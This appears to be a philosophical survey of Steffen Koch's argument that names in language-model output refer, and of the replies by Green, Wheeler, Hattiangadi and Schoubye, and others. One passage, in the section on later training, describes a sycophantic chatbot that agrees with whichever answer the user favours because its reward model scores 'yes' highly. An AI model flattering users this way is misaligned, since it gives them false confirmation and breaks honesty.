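# Steffen Koch on what reference in language models does and does not show about machine understanding

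## How does Koch argue that words produced by a language model refer?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. For example, "Barack Obama" refers to a man and "gold" to a metal. Nobody doubts that the name refers to Obama when a person writes "Barack Obama was a senator". Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether it refers to anyone when a language model produces the same sentence, because the model has learned only from text and has never met or seen him.

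Steffen Koch works on the philosophy of language, metaphilosophy and experimental philosophy, according to Bielefeld University's page *Dr. Steffen Koch*, and wrote a dissertation defending conceptual engineering, the project of improving people's concepts instead of only describing them. Some of his earlier work, listed on PhilArchive, deals with the worry that speakers may have little control over a word's meaning if that meaning depends on the word's causal history. This worry also matters for machines.

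In June 2025 Koch published *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, whose title alludes to a dismissive label for systems that string words together without meaning anything. Koch argues that many expressions in LLM text refer to objects, events, relations and properties in the world, and that when they do, they refer to the same ones as the expressions of human speakers. The second claim matters because readers would misunderstand nearly everything a model produced if its words referred to other things, for example if "Obama" referred to a statistical pattern associated with the man.

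Both claims concern semantic reference, which is what a word stands for in a language. Speaker reference is what someone means to pick out when using the word on a given occasion. Mitchell Green, who replied to Koch in August 2025 in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who admires "that deerhound" when the dog in the yard is a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, although the word "deerhound" refers to dogs of another breed. The distinction goes back to *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) by Saul Kripke, the American philosopher on whose work Koch builds. Koch asks only what a language model's words refer to, and sets aside what the model intends to talk about, if it intends anything.

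Whether a model's words refer matters because truth depends on reference. "Kripke was a philosopher" is true because "Kripke" stands for a certain man and that man was a philosopher. Koch imagines a random letter generator that happens to produce that same sequence, and holds that the result is not an English sentence, though it matches one letter for letter. Koch asks whether an LLM is more like the generator or more like a person who writes the sentence. If it is like the generator, then it is a mistake even to say that a model has got its facts wrong, because its output is not about anything and so cannot be false.

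### The octopus and the grounding problem

The best-known case for the generator comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well enough, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with phrases that used to follow similar messages. It has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

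Bender and Koller conclude that a system with access only to linguistic form (the marks or sounds themselves) cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. Koch remarks that they do not separate reference from the rest of meaning, so readers have to guess how the argument applies to reference. He sees little reason to think they would be less sceptical about it. Whether the octopus understands anything is a separate question.

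The octopus example draws on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. For a system's symbols to have meaning in their own right, and not just to a reader who interprets them, something has to connect them to the world. Critics of LLMs usually add that this connection must run through perception, action or desire, a claim Koch disputes.

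### Martha, who has heard one false thing

The idea that a speaker must be able to pick out the thing she is talking about is part of descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Koch states the view roughly as Kripke reconstructed it from Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this account, competent users of a proper name all associate some description with it that fits only one thing, or at least fits one thing better than it fits anything else. The description gives the name its meaning, which determines the referent. So anyone who uses the name to refer must know something that singles out its bearer.

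Language models would do badly by this standard, because knowledge is a mental state and Koch assumes that LLMs have no mental states. Even a model with knowledge would have to work out which facts belong to the meaning of a name and which just happen to be true of the person. Its training text contains the year Obama took office and his share of the vote, for example, but does not indicate which kind of fact each one is.

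Koch replies that people fail the standard too. In his example, Martha has lived for years with an isolated community in the South Pacific and first hears of Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. Each time she is talking about Obama, even though the only description she has is false of him and true of several billion other people.

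Koch admits that this doesn't refute descriptivism. Martha does believe that Obama is the person her informant called "Obama", and a descriptivist can try to build a theory on descriptions of that sort. Koch doesn't pursue the dispute further, so the argument assumes that Kripke was broadly right about names. Many people think he was, but anyone who doesn't has no reason yet to accept what follows.

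### The chain of users

Semantic externalists, who side with Kripke, hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, which the speaker may not know. According to Kripke's causal theory of reference, someone first attaches a name to a thing, either in its presence, as parents do with a baby, or by stipulating that the name stands for whatever fits a certain description. The name then passes from user to user. In Kripke's example, a person picked up the name of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace, has forgotten from whom, and can't tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. That person still refers to Feynman, because the chain of users leads back to him.

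Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) applied this picture to language models before Koch did, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same words from Luke, a logic student who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only through one short, mistaken sentence. Luke is wrong, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but his message is still about Peano, while the ants' tracks are not about anyone. Luke has no experience of Peano and cannot tell him from Gödel, so neither of these abilities can explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the word.

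They borrow two further cases from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the first, everything on Twin Earth looks as it does on Earth, but the liquid in the rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. Before the rise of chemistry, speakers on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water", but their words stood for different liquids. In the second, a person who, like many people, cannot tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and calls it a beech. She has made a mistake, which shows that her word "beech" refers to beeches. She would do no better at identifying the trees in a row than the octopus would at identifying the fruit in a row, yet nobody concludes that her words fail to refer.

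The text that goes into a language model consists of what Mandelkern and Linzen call "forms with particular histories of referential use", but they stop short of claiming that the output inherits those histories. In their closing example, Izzy has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and learns to use it. Most people would grant that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably means it. The case makes it plausible that an isolated speaker can refer, but it cannot show that a speaker without intentions can, because Izzy has intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a language model can have one, a gap that Koch tries to close.

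### What must the borrower intend?

Kripke did require speakers to intend, when they learn a name, to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain instead of joining the old one. If LLMs have no mental states, they have no intentions, so it seems they can't borrow names. The philosopher Fintan Mallory had already raised this objection in arguing that meaningful talk from chatbots is a useful fiction.

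Koch responds by asking what the intention has to be, and when a speaker has to have it. The speaker might need to intend to refer to a particular person, who is in fact the person others call by the name (philosophers call this a *de re* intention). She might need only to intend to refer to whomever the others refer to, whoever that may be (a *de dicto* intention). Or it might be enough that she does not intend to use the name differently. Any of these could apply when she first borrows the name or each time she uses it afterwards. Koch's verdicts on the combinations come out like this:

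| What the speaker needs | On first borrowing the name | On each later use |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to refer to a particular person | Too strong | Too strong |
| An intention to refer to whomever earlier users refer to | Plausible for people | Too strong |
| No intention to use the name differently | Too weak by itself | Enough |

An intention about a particular person would require the speaker to know who that person is, and the point of the causal theory was that she can refer to that person without knowing this. For later uses of a name, even a general intention to use it as others do is too strong a requirement. People mostly use names automatically. They may plan to tell a friend something about Obama, but they do not intend, each time they say "Obama", to use the name as others do, and it still refers.

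Borrowing a word for the first time is different, because something has to connect the new use to the earlier ones. Just starting to make the same sound as other people isn't enough to join a chain. Koch accepts this, and the whole argument about machines depends on it.

Jens Kipper and Zeynep Soysal object to treating the two moments so differently. They argue that if only the first intention counted, a speaker who had once deferred to others could never give the word a new meaning, even if she wanted to. Koch answers that an intention to deviate changes the reference whenever she forms it, but it does not follow that she must keep renewing her intention to conform to preserve the reference. This seems right, and it leaves a fairly modest requirement, the continuity condition, that something must secure continuity between earlier uses of a name and the new user's own. In people an intention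 meets this condition, and Koch's central move is to allow that something else could meet it instead.

### How training could do the work of an intention

Developers train an LLM in roughly three steps. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous corpus to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Instruction training then teaches it to respond to requests. Without this step, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Finally, reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes its answers towards what people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Koch argues that the model borrows names during pre-training. He says that developers build LLMs to "henceforth apply words in just the same way" as the training texts do, and that this design provides the continuity that Martha provides by intending to go along with her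 informant.

The name "Barack Obama" illustrates Koch's argument. In 1961 a couple in Honolulu name their baby Barack Obama. They use the name with relatives and friends, and over the years it spreads to classmates, colleagues, voters and journalists. When these people write "Barack Obama", their use of the name depends on a chain of earlier uses that goes back to the naming. Their texts end up in a corpus. Pre-training adjusts the model's numerical parameters over a vast number of examples, until the model predicts the name in the places where those writers would use it. Later a user asks who was president of the United States in 2010, and the model outputs "Barack Obama". On Koch's account, the name in that output refers to the man from Honolulu because the series of steps leads back to him and nothing along the way attached the name to anything else. If the model had instead said that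 he was born in Kenya, the output would have been a false claim about the same man, just as Martha's remark was.

A model's words could also come to refer in ways other than through training. Koch allows that a model could introduce a new name by giving a description, though it cannot name a thing by pointing at it. It could also pick up an unfamiliar name from a user during a conversation, but Koch expects that reference to last only as long as the chat.

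Koch's clearest explanation of why design can substitute for an intention is in a reply to Green, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025). Kripke needed the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark. People can carry on a naming practice or drop it, and which they do depends on what they intend. An LLM has no such choice, because its designers built it to continue the practices in its training text. Koch concedes in the original article that this is a contingent fact about present systems. The argument would not cover a model trained to depart from human usage, for example by shuffling all the names in the corpus. Critics dispute this step. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that borrowing requires a deferential intention, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that training on word statistics puts a model on the chain at all.

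Koch presents the assumption that LLMs have no mental states as one that makes the argument harder. If words can refer with no mind behind them, anyone who thinks that models do have minds should find reference easier to accept. This is mostly right, but the assumption also helps Koch in the reply to Green, which cites the model's inability to intend a different referent as part of the reason why its use of a name stays continuous with the training text. A model with intentions could form a deviant one, like the owner of the aardvark. Dropping the assumption would probably weaken the argument only slightly, since people can also form deviant intentions and their names refer well enough.

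Koch's conclusion is only about the words, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. LLM text may have semantic reference without speaker reference. Or the two may always coincide for a system that cannot intend anything unusual, so that the model refers to whatever its words refer to. Koch leans towards the second option but doesn't argue for it.

### Beyond Kripke and beyond names

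Some externalists think that Kripke's version of the theory is mistaken, because a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. The standard example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Europeans who meant only to follow local usage came to apply it to the island. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. Michael Devitt also considers more than the first naming, stressing in *Historical–causal theories* (1998) that people typically ground a name in its bearer many times, in later perceptual encounters.

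These theories seem harder to apply to machines, since Evans understood information as a set of belief-like states and Devitt speaks of the thoughts that lead someone to use a name. Koch accepts that if mental states are essential to the theories, they imply that LLM text does not refer, but mental states may not be essential. He follows Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal to strip externalist theories of features peculiar to human beings. The information that Obama is a former president can be stored in a notebook, in someone's memory or on a computer. For an LLM, the information associated with a name would be stored statistical data about the words that occur around it. The model's "Obama" then refers to the dominant causal source of whatever information the writers of the training texts associate with "Obama".

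Koch rightly calls these proposals rough sketches. In the revised version of Evans's account, the human writers' information selects the referent, and the model's own data only lead back to those writers. This looks much like Kripke's chain with a different account of its human end, so it will mainly reassure someone who already thinks that a model can inherit reference.

The other extension matters more, because names make up only a small part of any text. Kripke thought that "gold" works much like a name. People use samples to fix its reference as the substance that all or almost all of those samples consist of. People talked about water long before anyone discovered that it is H2O, so what they knew about it cannot have determined what counted as water. If people pass such words on to one another as they do names, training passes them on to language models as well.

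Koch then follows the philosopher Christian Nimtz, who argues that a wider class of terms, paradigm terms, has these traits. A paradigm term applies to whatever stands in the right relation to certain actual samples. For example, "is water" applies to any liquid of the same sort as the stuff in some actual sample. How people introduced the term matters more than whether it corresponds to a natural kind, so social terms like "money", "woman" and "point guard" can also be paradigm terms. Sally Haslanger similarly holds that externalism can apply wherever there are relatively objective types, whether social or natural.

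However, Green points out that Koch does not consider quantifiers, logical constants or modals, such as "every", "not" and "might". Nobody fixed the meaning of "not" by pointing at a sample of it. Such words arguably get their meaning from what they contribute to the truth or falsity of whole sentences. The omission is awkward, since reference mattered in the first place because it lets sentences be true or false. Whether Martha's "Barack Obama was not born in the United States" is true depends on "not" as much as on "Obama". Training presumably passes on the use of "not" along with everything else, but its meaning would then come from the pattern of use, with no chain back to a thing or a sample, and Koch's argument from chains does not support that.

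## Can words refer when the system producing them intends nothing?

Green agrees with Koch that the names in LLM text refer, and objects only to Koch's argument for that conclusion. The argument uses the design of LLMs in place of an intention, and Green disputes its claim that developers build LLMs to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do.

Green's first objection is that people don't appear to learn words the way models do. A model represents pieces of text as vectors, which are points in a continuous mathematical space, according to how those pieces are distributed over a huge corpus. Some psychological theories may hold that people do something similar, but then Koch needs one of those theories to be true. Green's second objection is about what speakers do with words. One text in the corpus might record somebody looking at a beach ball and calling it red, and others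 might record apologies or warnings. A model without perception can't describe a ball in front of it, and Koch has chosen not to credit models with the sophistication that apologies and warnings require.

Koch's reply appeared in December 2025, according to Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* (2025). Koch answers that the claim was about what developers build the systems to do, which is to mimic human usage as closely as possible, and that very different mechanisms could achieve this. The systems' lack of perception doesn't rule out reference, since the causal theory was designed for speakers who can't pick out what they are talking about. A person who could not apologise or warn anyone could still refer to people by name.

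This seems right as far as it goes, but Green also remarks that a claim about how machines are designed is not quite a claim about what they do. In the original article, Koch says that developers build the system so that deviant uses cannot occur, which is a claim about the result. In the reply, he puts more weight on the developers' aim. He does not choose between the two, though they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a faulty training run produced a model that swapped "Obama" and "Clinton" throughout. If the aim counts, the model produces many false statements about Obama, as a confused person would, but if the result counts, its "Obama" may now refer to Clinton.

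The reply does not address a further point Green makes. Koch considered requiring either an explicit intention to use a name as others do or merely the absence of a contrary intention. Green thinks the plausible requirement lies in between. The speaker must intend to use the name as the person she heard it from did, but this intention may be implicit, like those that govern walking and eating. If we asked someone who had been talking about Obama whether she meant a particular person, she would say yes. If she said she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to anyone. But this looks like evidence about speaker reference. The name she uttered would still be Obama's name, and Green should agree, because his own alternative lets words keep their meaning even when the speaker has no idea what they mean.

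### Grammar instead of a chain

The alternative comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished several acts a speaker performs in saying something. A phatic act is uttering words as belonging to a certain language and grammar. Green could perform one by uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Somebody could then report, "Mitch said, 'Mbwa anabweka'", and the quoted words would still mean that the dog barks, and might be true. If dust settled on a counter in the same shapes, it would not form words, because grammar had no influence on how it fell. Someone who utters the sentence knowing what it means performs a locutionary act. If she also commits herself to its being true, she performs an illocutionary act as well.

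Green takes no position on whether machines can do either of the last two. But there is strong evidence that LLMs are sensitive to grammar, so he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry the usual meanings. This account covers "not" and "every" as well as "Obama", and it requires no baptisms. It also lets Green explain the sceptics' mistake, which he thinks is to infer "its words have no linguistic meaning" from "the machine has no communicative intent".

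The first of Koch's two main objections is that phatic acts themselves require intentions. Austin's definition includes uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, which Koch takes to mean intending them to belong to it. In an example Koch borrows from Indrek Reiland, a competent speaker who coughs and happens to make a noise just like "go" hasn't performed a phatic act. In another example, from John Searle, Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War, and he recites a line of German poetry he doesn't understand, hoping to pass for a German. He performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a German sentence.

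The second objection is that grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. Koch, a competent speaker of English, makes up the name "Buguhajorishka". Perhaps someone is called that, but Koch has had no contact with them, even indirectly, and has clearly not referred to them. Descriptivists can explain the link between name and bearer by a description, and Kripke by a chain of users, but grammatical competence is the same whoever the name belongs to.

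Green could answer that "Buguhajorishka" isn't a word of any language Koch was speaking, whereas a phatic act uses words from an existing vocabulary. That would give the right verdict, but Green would then have to explain what makes a string of letters the name from that vocabulary rather than a lookalike, and the obvious candidate is the word's history. So the example counts most against Green's claim that he can do without Kripke.

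The objection about intentions is more awkward for Koch himself. He concludes that an LLM that utters an English sentence has used language, rather than imitated it, only if it intends the sentence to be English. He also assumes that LLMs intend nothing. It follows that LLM output isn't language, and presumably that the names in it don't refer, which is the opposite of what Koch set out to show. Koch can avoid this by letting design replace this intention too, since developers build LLMs to produce English as English, but then Green can give the same reply.

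Koch ends by warning that a view like Green's makes meaning and reference too easy. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a similar worry about accounts like Koch's, that appealing to inherited histories of use risks making reference "look too thin". Like a language model, a phone keyboard that suggests "Obama" after "Barack" owes the suggestion to human texts, and its makers built it to continue as people would. Koch's condition therefore seems to count the suggestion as referring to Obama. This is probably acceptable, since a name printed on a badge also refers, and Koch at least explains what connects the name to the man. But on both Green's account and Koch's, the system itself has to do very little for its words to refer.

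### Posts as data about words

Samuel Wheeler, an emeritus professor at the University of Connecticut, accepts that LLM output can be true or false but denies that a chain of communication makes it so. A version of his *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is dated 28 October 2025. Koch's reply to Green came later and doesn't discuss it.

Wheeler thinks that Koch misdescribes training. People's internet posts are about things, but training uses them only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, and what either of them meant would be irrelevant. Wheeler thinks training uses a model's corpus in the same way, so the model never joins the chain.

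Wheeler argues that meaning comes instead from the designers' purposes. He imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, also called Samuel, to which their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Similarly, a thermostat's reading can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, roughly what a thing is supposed to do, and takes the proper function of an LLM to be giving true and relevant answers. He grants Koch that the intentions of the people who wrote the training texts matter. If a perfect duplicate of an LLM came together by accident, with no human text behind it, its output would contain no truths.

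Wheeler uses ChatGPT's answers as part of his evidence, reporting that it is "quite explicit" that Koch's description of it is wrong. The exchanges he cites for this are ordinary accounts of tokens and next-word prediction, and they don't mention Koch's claim. When Wheeler asked why he should believe its self-descriptions, ChatGPT answered that they should be treated as testimony from a well-read agent without introspection. Another of its answers is closer to Koch's view, stating that the vector for "Botticelli" "literally inherits its shape from the collective linguistic data". None of this refutes Wheeler, because his outline of pre-training is roughly right regardless of how reliable ChatGPT is.

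A follower of Koch can accept that outline, as Koch could accept Green's point about vectors, because the claim was never about how the model processes text. The remaining dispute is whether a process that ignores meaning can pass reference on. A photocopier registers only light and dark, yet a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is still about pesticides. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) uses the comparison with copying devices to explain how even new sentences from an LLM could inherit meaning from human text. The comparison also shows why the example of counting "and" is misleading, since counting yields a number, whereas training yields a system that goes on producing the word where writers would. Wheeler himself uses Koch's phrase about picking up and applying words to describe what the designers succeeded in building.

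The role of designers is a problem for Wheeler's own account. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) contrast chatbots with older text-generating programs, whose engineers decided what each part of the output would convey. They discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg to send over "those pieces", apparently meaning her essays. No designer had decided that the phrase would refer to her essays. Koch's appeal to design requires less of developers, who need not know what any name stands for if they can build a system that keeps using names as before. This works better for "Obama" than for "those pieces", since the corpus contained no use of that phrase for Guinzburg's essays.

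The appeal to earlier use works even less well for names that a model coins, which Lederman and Mahowald treat as a separate problem for the idea that LLM text gets its meaning from human text. If a model finds a bug in a user's program, names it and keeps using the name, there is no earlier use to continue. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description, but stipulating what a name will stand for seems to require an intention, and Koch doesn't explain what would take the intention's place.

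### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (September 2025), reach the conclusion that Koch, Green and Wheeler all want to avoid. They need only two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. LLMs don't have them.

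Koch accepts the second premise as a working assumption but denies the first for names and paradigm terms. More exactly, he agrees that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as earlier users did, but denies that this is true of every borrower.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases in which the same words could say different things. Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in the window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see what the object is, so her listeners will naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye nevertheless expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the comparison is with people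 in general. What "There is something in the boot" means depends on whether the speaker is using British or Canadian English. They argue that every expression depends on the speaker in this way, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it to one set of conventions.

They require only an implicit intention, which a speaker has when a thought containing a certain concept causes her words. She need not think about conventions. LLMs lack even this implicit intention, they argue. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which often don't match words, and training then rewards only the prediction of tokens. The same kind of system could train on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing inside it would distinguish them from text.

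Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply to externalists is aimed at Mandelkern and Linzen, and at Cappelen and Dever, and does not mention Koch. It relies on Kripke's example of naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Without an intention to defer, they say, a borrowed name gets either a new referent or none. A system that can't decide to rename anything is unlikely to give a name a new referent, so the more serious possibility is that its names refer to nothing. On Koch's view, reference depends on continuity, and an intention is one way to secure it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come closest to meeting this point when they imagine that the training texts came from speakers of English\*, which has the same syntax as English but quite different meanings. If the statistics were the same, training would produce the same model and the same outputs, so the outputs are not sensitive to meaning. But an externalist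 should expect this, because two identical models could refer to different things if their words had different histories, as with "water" on Earth and Twin Earth.

Ambiguity is a harder problem for Koch. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on Cappelen and Dever's view, if a famous boxer is the main source of the model's data on the name "Muhammad", the name will refer to the boxer even when the model is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. Koch's chains need not work that way, but he must still explain which chain a given use belongs to. The absence of a contrary intention can't determine this when the corpus contains many chains. Green isn't worried by the similar case of "Aristotle", the name of a philosopher and of a shipping magnate, because the rest of the sentence will often settle the referent, and where it doesn't, there may be no fact of the matter.

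Stone and Stojnić have a better answer, because they reject the first premise for people too. Someone aiming for "tennis racket" sometimes says "tennis bat", producing a word she did not intend. On standard psychological models of speech, a concept activates several related entries in the speaker's mental lexicon and the most active one is selected, so which word she has uttered depends on the process that produced it. An LLM also has such a process. Its attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others around it, gives "racket" a different internal representation in different contexts. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that "bat" has one vector whatever it refers to is true only of the model's first step. Differences in later steps could determine whether a particular "Muhammad" belongs to the boxer's chain or the bank customer's.

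In another of Stone and Stojnić's cases, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", so the nurse tests a patient. The message had a meaning that the doctor never intended to convey to the nurse. But the doctor did intend to write English and had already learned the word "test". Similarly, the speaker who made the slip of the tongue had learned the word "bat" long before. These cases support Koch's view that later uses of a word need no fresh intention, but they don't show that a speaker could borrow the word in the first place without an intention.

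In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp argues that words can get meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person producing them, or from the language that person is using. Human speech has both kinds of meaning, Pepp argues, and LLM text has only the second. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that using a language requires intentions. Koch's continuity condition is an attempt to say what it could require instead.

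Their treatment of "and" may also give Koch an account of logical words, which he lacks. They grant, for the sake of argument, that logical words get their meaning from patterns of inference. But an electrical circuit can follow the pattern for "and" without meaning anything, so the word expresses conjunction only if the phrases on either side of it have content. They hold that in LLM text those phrases have none. If Koch is right about names and kind terms, though, the phrases already have much of the content they need. He could then explain "Obama" by its chain and "and" or "not" by their pattern of use, though he doesn't make this argument himself.

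### What later training does to continuity

Koch thinks that present systems preserve continuity, though he concedes that this is a contingent fact about them. His reason is that pre-training aims to produce a perfect next-token predictor. But pre-training is only the first stage, and Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what LLMs can do.

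Stone and Stojnić describe current chatbots as systems trained to maximise a score from a reward model, which estimates what human raters would prefer. This score may not consistently favour texts that convey any particular proposition. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. A flattering system might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, because its reward model gives higher scores to answers containing the word "yes". Newer systems add instructions from the developer, retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning, but in Stone and Stojnić's view the same reward model still guides what the system outputs.

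It is therefore no longer quite accurate to say that developers build these systems to apply words just as the corpus does. Reference probably survives this fairly well, since a flatterer who says false things about Obama is still talking about Obama. Raters also read the answers as ordinary English, and a model that used "Paris" for Lyon would score badly, so human feedback helps keep words to their usual use. Reference is less secure in text that nobody reads or scores. If the reward depended only on a final answer that software can check, nothing at that stage would penalise a word in the intermediate reasoning for drifting from its usual use, and "Madagascar" shows that a name can drift without anyone intending it. Koch would then have to decide whether reference depends on the developers' aim or on the resulting usage, because the usage might have changed while the aim had not.

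Training on text that earlier models wrote looks less threatening. Koch already allows that people could pick up a new name from a model, so presumably another model could too. If "Obama" refers in the first model's output, the second model borrows it much as Martha did from her informant, only through a longer chain. But if a model mistakenly invents a scholar for a footnote, nobody has attached that name to anyone, and later models can repeat it indefinitely without referring to anybody. That would be so even if a scholar of the same name happened to exist, for the same reason that Koch's "Buguhajorishka" did not refer.

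## Does reference show that a language model understands anything?

On Koch's account, a speaker can borrow a name with almost no knowledge, as Martha did with one false belief. So we can infer very little about what a speaker knows from the fact that a name she uses refers. For a language model we can infer nothing, because Koch designed the argument to work for a system that knows nothing. A small model from several years ago, which becomes incoherent after a paragraph, gets its reference in the same way as the most capable model now in use, so any difference in how much they understand must come from something other than reference.

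The argument also does not support the opposite conclusion, that models have no minds. Koch assumes that present LLMs lack mental states, or at least lack them "in the sense in which we do", and mentions broad agreement about this but does not argue for it. Showing that LLMs could refer without mental states does not show that they have none.

### Four things the complaint can mean

People who say that language models "understand nothing" may mean any of these:

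1. The models' words refer to nothing.
2. The models can't identify what their words refer to, as someone might fail to pick a coconut out of a row of objects.
3. The models have no beliefs or intentions.
4. The models grasp no relations between concepts, such as the relation between being a bachelor and being unmarried.

A person can have some of these without the others. Martha could not identify Obama in a line-up, yet she has plenty of beliefs and intentions, and her word for him refers. A physicist blind from birth may know exactly how red relates to orange and to wavelengths of light but be unable to tell which of two balls is red.

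Koch rebuts only the claim that a language model's words refer to nothing. He grants that models have no beliefs or intentions, accepts in the reply to Green that they cannot perceive, and has no account of what grasping a relation between concepts requires. On the octopus, he writes only that externalism shows why the case is "not an adequate test for reference". He does not say that the octopus understands the word "coconut", and its failure to recognise a coconut might still be a good reason to say that it doesn't.

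Green warns against inferring a lack of meaning from a lack of communicative intent. His warning applies to all four readings, since denying one of them doesn't settle the others. He is responding to the best-known attack on "stochastic parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Green points out that "crepuscular" means "active at dawn and dusk" even though most English speakers don't know how to use it. But if the word keeps its meaning when said by someone who doesn't know what it means, then a meaningful word on a screen doesn't show that whatever put it there knows the meaning. Green carefully avoids the question of whether machines understand language.

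### Where Koch's separation blurs

Koch doesn't always distinguish reference from understanding this clearly. In the abstract, he opposes scholars who think that LLMs are "ultimately incapable of understanding and producing meaningful texts" and promises a more optimistic view, which a reader could take as a promise to defend understanding. In the conclusion, he is more careful and is optimistic "at least with respect to reference". He also describes instruction training as teaching the model "to understand instructions". Engineers talk this way, but Koch can hardly mean it literally, because he has just assumed that the model has no mental states. He doesn't argue for understanding anywhere in the body of the article, so the conclusion describes what he has shown more accurately than the abstract does.

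Koch's remarks on speaker reference are harder to dismiss. Philosophers noticed that speaker reference differs from semantic reference through mistakes, like that of the neighbour who says "deerhound" while looking at a wolfhound. A system that has nothing particular in mind can't make this kind of mistake. Koch has some sympathy for the view that such a system therefore always speaker-refers to whatever its words refer to. But if speaker reference is what a speaker intends to pick out, a system without intentions has none. Its inability to make such mistakes doesn't show otherwise, since the name on a conference badge never diverges from its bearer either, even though the badge isn't referring to anybody.

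Koch could use a less demanding notion of speaker reference, on which a system refers to something just by producing a word for it. But we could then learn nothing about a model's mind from the fact that it refers. He could instead drop the assumption that models have no mental states, but then he would need to argue that they have intentions. As it stands, the view is probably best read as a guess.

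### Aboutness without aims

Some of the confusion here comes from the word "intentionality", a technical term for being about something. It covers much more than intentions, which are plans or aims. Sentences, maps and photographs have intentionality, and so does the belief that Paris is in France, which isn't a plan to do anything. Koch argues that the words in LLM text have intentionality although the model has no intentions. They are about Obama or gold because of the history of human use behind them. Readers therefore aren't just projecting this aboutness onto the text, but it doesn't come from a mind belonging to the model either.

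Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a model can be about dogs, uranium or elections. In a 2026 summary of their view, they give two conditions. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, however indirect the causal route. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. They think states learned from text can meet the first condition, since the people who write the text live in the world and are shaped by it. For the second, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, training keeps the states that help it represent the world accurately.

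They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, citing evidence from board games. Researchers trained models to predict legal moves, then looked inside them and found that they encoded the position on the board in a way that affected which moves they produced. Nobody had given the models a board, but keeping track of one made the next move easier to predict.

This claim differs from Koch's, although both appeal to history. Koch requires only an unbroken practice of using a word, so on his account a model's words refer by the end of pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière require internal states with the right function, and for most subjects they are more confident that a model has these after fine-tuning. They also take seriously the possibility that a model's internal contents are partly "alien", tracking features of the world that matter for prediction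 or reward but match no human concept. The model's word "gold" could then refer to gold on Koch's account, while the states that produce the word classify things in some other way. Finding out what the model understood would require examining those states, and knowing what the word refers to would not help.

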